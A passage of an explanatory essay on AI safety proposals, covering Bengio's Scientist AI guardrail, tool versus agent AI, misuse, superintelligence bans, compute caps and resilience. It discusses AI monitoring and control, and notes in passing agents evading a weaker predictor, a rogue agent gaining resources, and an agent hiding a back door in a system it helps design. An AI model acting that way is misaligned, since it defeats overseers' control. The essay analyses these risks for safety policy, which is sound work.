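In this check, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, the predictor first considers the plausible meanings of a safety rule. For example, "don't harm customers" might or might not forbid closing the shop for an hour. The predictor then estimates the probability that the action would break the rule under at least one of those meanings. If that probability is above a threshold, the system blocks the action.

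*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version that compares the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing. It measures the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of harm. A patch that raised the chance of a serious fault from 0.1% to 2% would multiply the odds by about 20, so a rule against more than doubling the odds would block the patch.

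The comparison is useful because some situations are already dangerous. A patient might have a 30% chance of dying without an operation, and a rule that considered only the risk of death after the operation could forbid an operation that would help. But a rule against doubling the odds would also permit an action that raised the chance of death from 30% to 45%, since this multiplies the odds by only 1.9. The rule would probably also need a limit on the absolute increase in risk.

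The threshold also has to account for how many actions agents take, since small risks add up. To keep the total risk near 1% over 10,000 actions, the limit for each action would have to be about one in a million. It would be very hard to check whether a predictor is accurate at probabilities that small.

Bengio compares the predictor to a prison guard, who must not be deceptive even if the prisoner is. Bengio and colleagues say the predictor must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, since otherwise the agent could get around it. Guarding a superintelligent agent would therefore require a superintelligent predictor, so Scientist AI is an alternative to agentic superintelligence but not necessarily to superintelligence in general.

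### Progress since 2025

The main advance is the 2026 paper, which sets out a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. It concerns harms that would require many coordinated errors or very large ones. To bring about such a harm, a predictor would typically have to underestimate the danger again and again, in ways that fitted together. Bengio and colleagues expect few of the possible predictors at any level of accuracy to do this by chance, and training would give no reward for doing it. Their result is a limit on the probability of getting a dangerous predictor:

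probability ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of accuracy before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. If *C* were a billion, the formula would be useless because it would give a limit of 1, and no probability is greater than 1.

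Bengio and colleagues argue that *C* is small because training has no direct reason to favour dangerous predictors. Somebody who thinks having goals improves a system's predictions would expect *C* to be much larger. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and says the team has proposed experiments to test those assumptions.

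The paper also leaves important work undone. It specifies what contextualisation must achieve but doesn't give a complete method. It doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes, agents that people build on top of the predictor, or interactions between predictors. Its standard for safety is what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the available data, so it doesn't protect against dangers that the data don't reveal.

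LawZero is small for such an ambitious project. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that it had about 40 staff in July 2026 and was seeking money from the Canadian government. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources. LawZero had not decided on a final product, but its immediate aim was a guardrail that other companies could attach to their existing models.

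In a late 2026 CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio said that LawZero had turned to shorter-term goals because dangerous systems were arriving faster than he had expected. The 2025 plan already included a quick version of the guardrail, which developers would make by adapting an existing language model. This version is likely to be ready first, but the mathematical argument supports it least, because an existing language model has learned to imitate people, which the full design is supposed to avoid.

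### Will tools turn into agents?

Scientist AI is one of several proposals for tool AI, systems that give people advice and let them decide whether to act on it. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained the idea using Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver is free to ignore it. An agent would make the same calculation and then drive the car.

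Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI agents will outcompete AI tools in the market and be more intelligent. If a person has to approve a trading program's decisions, and the approval takes half of the total time, then speeding up the program can at most double the speed of the whole process. The better the program gets, the more a company gains by removing the person. People who supervise a capable machine also lose skills, and may eventually introduce more errors than they correct. Gwern thinks this happened around 2007 in chess games between human-computer teams, when more and more wins came from exploiting human mistakes.

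The market has moved in the direction Gwern expected. Tools that let agents take action now make up most of the downloads Stein counted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, similarly notes that AI companies make their systems more agentic because customers want it.

On intelligence, Gwern argues that a system that can act can also choose what to learn from. Suppose a machine part fails above some unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees. A learner that chooses its own tests can start at 500 and halve the remaining range each time, finding the answer to within a degree after ten tests. A learner limited to tests at random temperatures would typically need more than a thousand. AlphaGo, a real example, reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

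Scientist AI could capture some of this advantage. Bengio and colleagues want to train it to suggest the experiments that would most reduce its uncertainty, which people would carry out. In the example of the machine part, it would choose the temperatures and an engineer would run the tests. This is much better than random testing but slower than letting an agent run the laboratory, so the economic pressure remains.

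Another reply to Gwern is that language models get most of their intelligence from predicting a fixed body of data, and that more efficient ways to turn computing power into intelligence are hard to find. Future agents might then be fairly simple programs that consult a very large predictor. If so, Bengio's project looks more feasible, but people would probably build agents on top of his predictor as soon as they could.

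A predictor might even recommend that people turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes somebody asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be better at carrying out the plan than anyone on the staff, so the best plan could be to let it act. A tool could give this advice without any desire for freedom. Bengio and colleagues accept that people could easily make Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and then doing it.

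Gwern is probably right that an unrestricted market would favor agents. But people put up with slower machines when the law requires it or when they fear a disaster, and Gwern accepts that law or fear could slow or even stop the adoption of agents. Without such restrictions, Scientist AI seems more likely to become a guardrail on agents than to replace them.

### Catastrophe without agency

Even if nobody turned the predictor into an agent, it could still help people cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that plan and understand power for themselves, but people could supply both abilities. Suppose an intelligence service had a goalless superintelligence that could tell it how to break into any network or win over any minister. Its officers could choose the targets and decide when to act, as people did with Stuxnet, which had no goals of its own either. If the service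 used the system to seize power permanently, that would be a catastrophe for everyone else even though humans were in charge.

Bengio agrees that this is a serious problem. He told CBS News that even if researchers solved alignment, people might use superintelligent systems against one another for wealth or power, or out of hatred. The 2025 paper says people could use Scientist AI to design biological weapons or produce propaganda for particular audiences. As a technical remedy, it proposes a second copy of Scientist AI that withholds dangerous answers. That could stop an ordinary customer, but a government that controlled the system could remove the second copy. Bengio and colleagues therefore say laws and treaties are also necessary.

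Removing the system's goals would still make a difference. Human conspirators have to communicate, which leaves evidence, and they can direct only so many operations at once. Like human hackers, they also risk arrest and depend on accomplices who may refuse. These restraints would be weak or absent for a system that pursued its own goals. Scientist AI could therefore remove much of what would be new about the threat, while still making the existing threat from human attackers far more dangerous. Anyone who thinks misuse was always the main danger will find it a partial solution at best.

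### What exactly would a ban forbid?

If nobody built a superintelligence of any kind, there would be none to misuse. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing one until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, among the supporters. The statement has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures.

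The statement is much narrower than a call to stop AI research, and its preamble is favorable to AI tools. But it defines superintelligence by ability alone, as significantly outperforming all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would therefore also cover a superintelligent Scientist AI until both conditions were met. The statement is short and leaves open questions that a law would have to answer: who would enforce the prohibition, who would decide whether scientists agreed, and how anyone would know that a system in training was about to become superintelligent.

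Aguirre proposes that governments measure the computing power used to train and run AI models and put hard caps on both. A cap on training would limit how powerful a model could become, and a cap on operation would limit how fast it could work. Security features in the chips, like those in modern phones, could help enforce the caps.

Aguirre would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Developers of more limited systems would get some protection from such claims. The most dangerous systems would need extensive safety guarantees before anyone could develop them, while less powerful or more specialised ones would face lighter rules. He hopes these incentives would steer companies towards tools that are very capable but lack at least one of the three properties.

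Computing power is easier to measure than intelligence, but AI can become more capable without using more of it. Suppose better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year. After five years, a developer working under a fixed cap could achieve what would once have taken 32 times the permitted amount. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap to hold abilities steady.

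In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Andrea Miotti (2023), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, recommends a worldwide limit on computing power for advanced AI, along with emergency plans, protection for whistleblowers and talks on an agency to enforce the treaty. Countries would also promise to avoid an AI arms race. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) calls for a ban and argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Even if that is true, a government that thinks the risk is small and the military advantage large could still decide to build it.

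MIRI's draft treaty is meant to deal with such governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), countries that signed could not develop superintelligence or let anyone in their territory work towards it. They would not have to enforce the ban on other countries, but they would have to support, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to enforce it. Countries could use sanctions and, if nothing else worked, limited cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities involved.

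These last measures would be very hard to justify if superintelligence were only a stronger version of a familiar threat. No sensible government would bomb a rival's data centre to prevent another NotPetya, even a much more expensive one. An attack might be defensible if the alternative were probably extinction, but it could start a war between nuclear powers. The draft acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

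### Can one company slow things down?

A company can slow its own work without waiting for a treaty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

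The estimate comes from a model of future progress, so the exact number of days is uncertain. But a small effect isn't surprising, since Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued and its competitors did not have to stop. The delay could still be worthwhile if the company used the six weeks to make its next model safer.

Open models are an obstacle to longer delays too. Schneier objects to safeguards at AI companies because people can run unrestricted models on their own computers. Much the same objection applies to a pause, and on this view limits on a few companies are futile. The best open models are only months behind the best closed ones at hacking, so if the leading companies alone stopped for a year, open developers might catch up well before the year was over.

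Open and closed developers alike need a huge number of specialised chips to train a leading model. Only a handful of companies make these chips, so Aguirre thinks governments could enforce a cap through the supply chain. An essay in the online magazine Persuasion likewise argues that the industrial process is large enough to monitor. A cap on all large training runs would cover both kinds of developer, so it is a good way to deal with future models as long as the countries that matter cooperate, but it does nothing about the models that people have already downloaded.

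Chips may not remain a bottleneck, though. The essay warns that within a few years, better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could let people build superintelligence with so few resources that no one would detect it. Even terrorists might then be able to do it. Its author takes this as a reason to act soon, but it is also a reason to doubt that a ban based on chips could last for decades.

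Bengio has become more insistent on stopping the growth of AI's capabilities. In his 2025 talk he thought it very unlikely that anyone would halt it, so he concentrated on removing harmful intentions. By late 2026 he was telling CBS News that it urgently needed to be stopped, above all by dealing with the computing power that companies use to train new models. He pointed out that during the pandemic, governments acted without waiting a decade for an international agreement. That speed is encouraging, but people could see the virus spreading and killing, whereas many do not yet believe that superintelligence is dangerous.

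A delay is worth much more if the first serious failure could be permanent. With ordinary cyberattacks, defenders learn a lot from the attacks themselves, and a pause also holds back useful technology. If people might not get a second chance, they have to learn beforehand, and a delay gives them more time to do so.

### Stronger defences

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in the hands of a few organisations. They consider such policies hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build AI models is already widespread. They also think these policies would make society more fragile by leaving it dependent on a few models. A flaw in one of them could affect many people at once, much as a faulty CrowdStrike update did in 2024.

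They argue that the best place to stop misuse is often outside the AI model. When somebody asks a model to write a persuasive email, it can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud. An email provider has a better chance of recognising a fraudulent message, and a bank may be able to stop the payment even if the message gets through.

Resilience can reduce the harm from attacks without preventing any of them. Suppose criminals shut down a hospital's computers once a year, and each day without them costs $1 million. If recovery takes 20 days, the hospital loses $20 million a year. If backups and regular practice cut recovery to two days, it loses $2 million, which is as good as preventing nine attacks out of ten. The same preparations would help if an AI agent or a faulty update caused the shutdown, so the hospital doesn't have to know the cause in advance.

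However, this reasoning assumes that the hospital can recover. If a superintelligence took permanent control, there would be no recovery to speed up. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect this, because they think people can keep capable systems from gaining that much power. Someone who expects a superintelligence to gain it anyway could support all their measures and still think them inadequate.

Good defences might still make such a takeover less likely. A rogue agent would need computers, money and human help, which are harder to get in a society that protects its networks and checks unusual payments. Better monitoring could also reveal smaller incidents early enough for people to learn from them. These are strong reasons to invest in resilience, even for someone who thinks the threat is new.

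The main practical problem is time. The emergency response teams that followed the Morris worm took more than a decade to spread widely, while AI agents took about eight months in 2026 to progress from AISI's weak test network to its hardened one. AI can also help defenders work faster, but it can't make every hospital replace its old computers.

### Do the proposals conflict?

Most of these proposals can work together. A delay would give people time to strengthen their defences, and a trustworthy predictor could help them find weaknesses. *AI Safety* recommends using Scientist AI alongside other, partly independent controls. This makes sense because the paper's mathematical argument leaves out a lot.

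The alternatives also conflict with one another. Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to become safer and more accurate with more computing power, but a strict cap on training would restrict it too. A ban also depends on keeping the means of building advanced AI in few hands, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that kind of concentration makes society fragile. A government that expected AI to remain a familiar kind of threat would have good reason to avoid that concentration, while one that expected an uncontrollable superintelligence might accept it as the lesser danger.

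Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that people might one day need a safe agentic superintelligence to defend themselves against a rogue one, since treaties can reduce but not eliminate the risk that somebody builds a dangerous system. They would use Scientist AI rather than an existing agent to investigate whether a safe one is possible, because an agent might hide a back door in the system it was helping to design.
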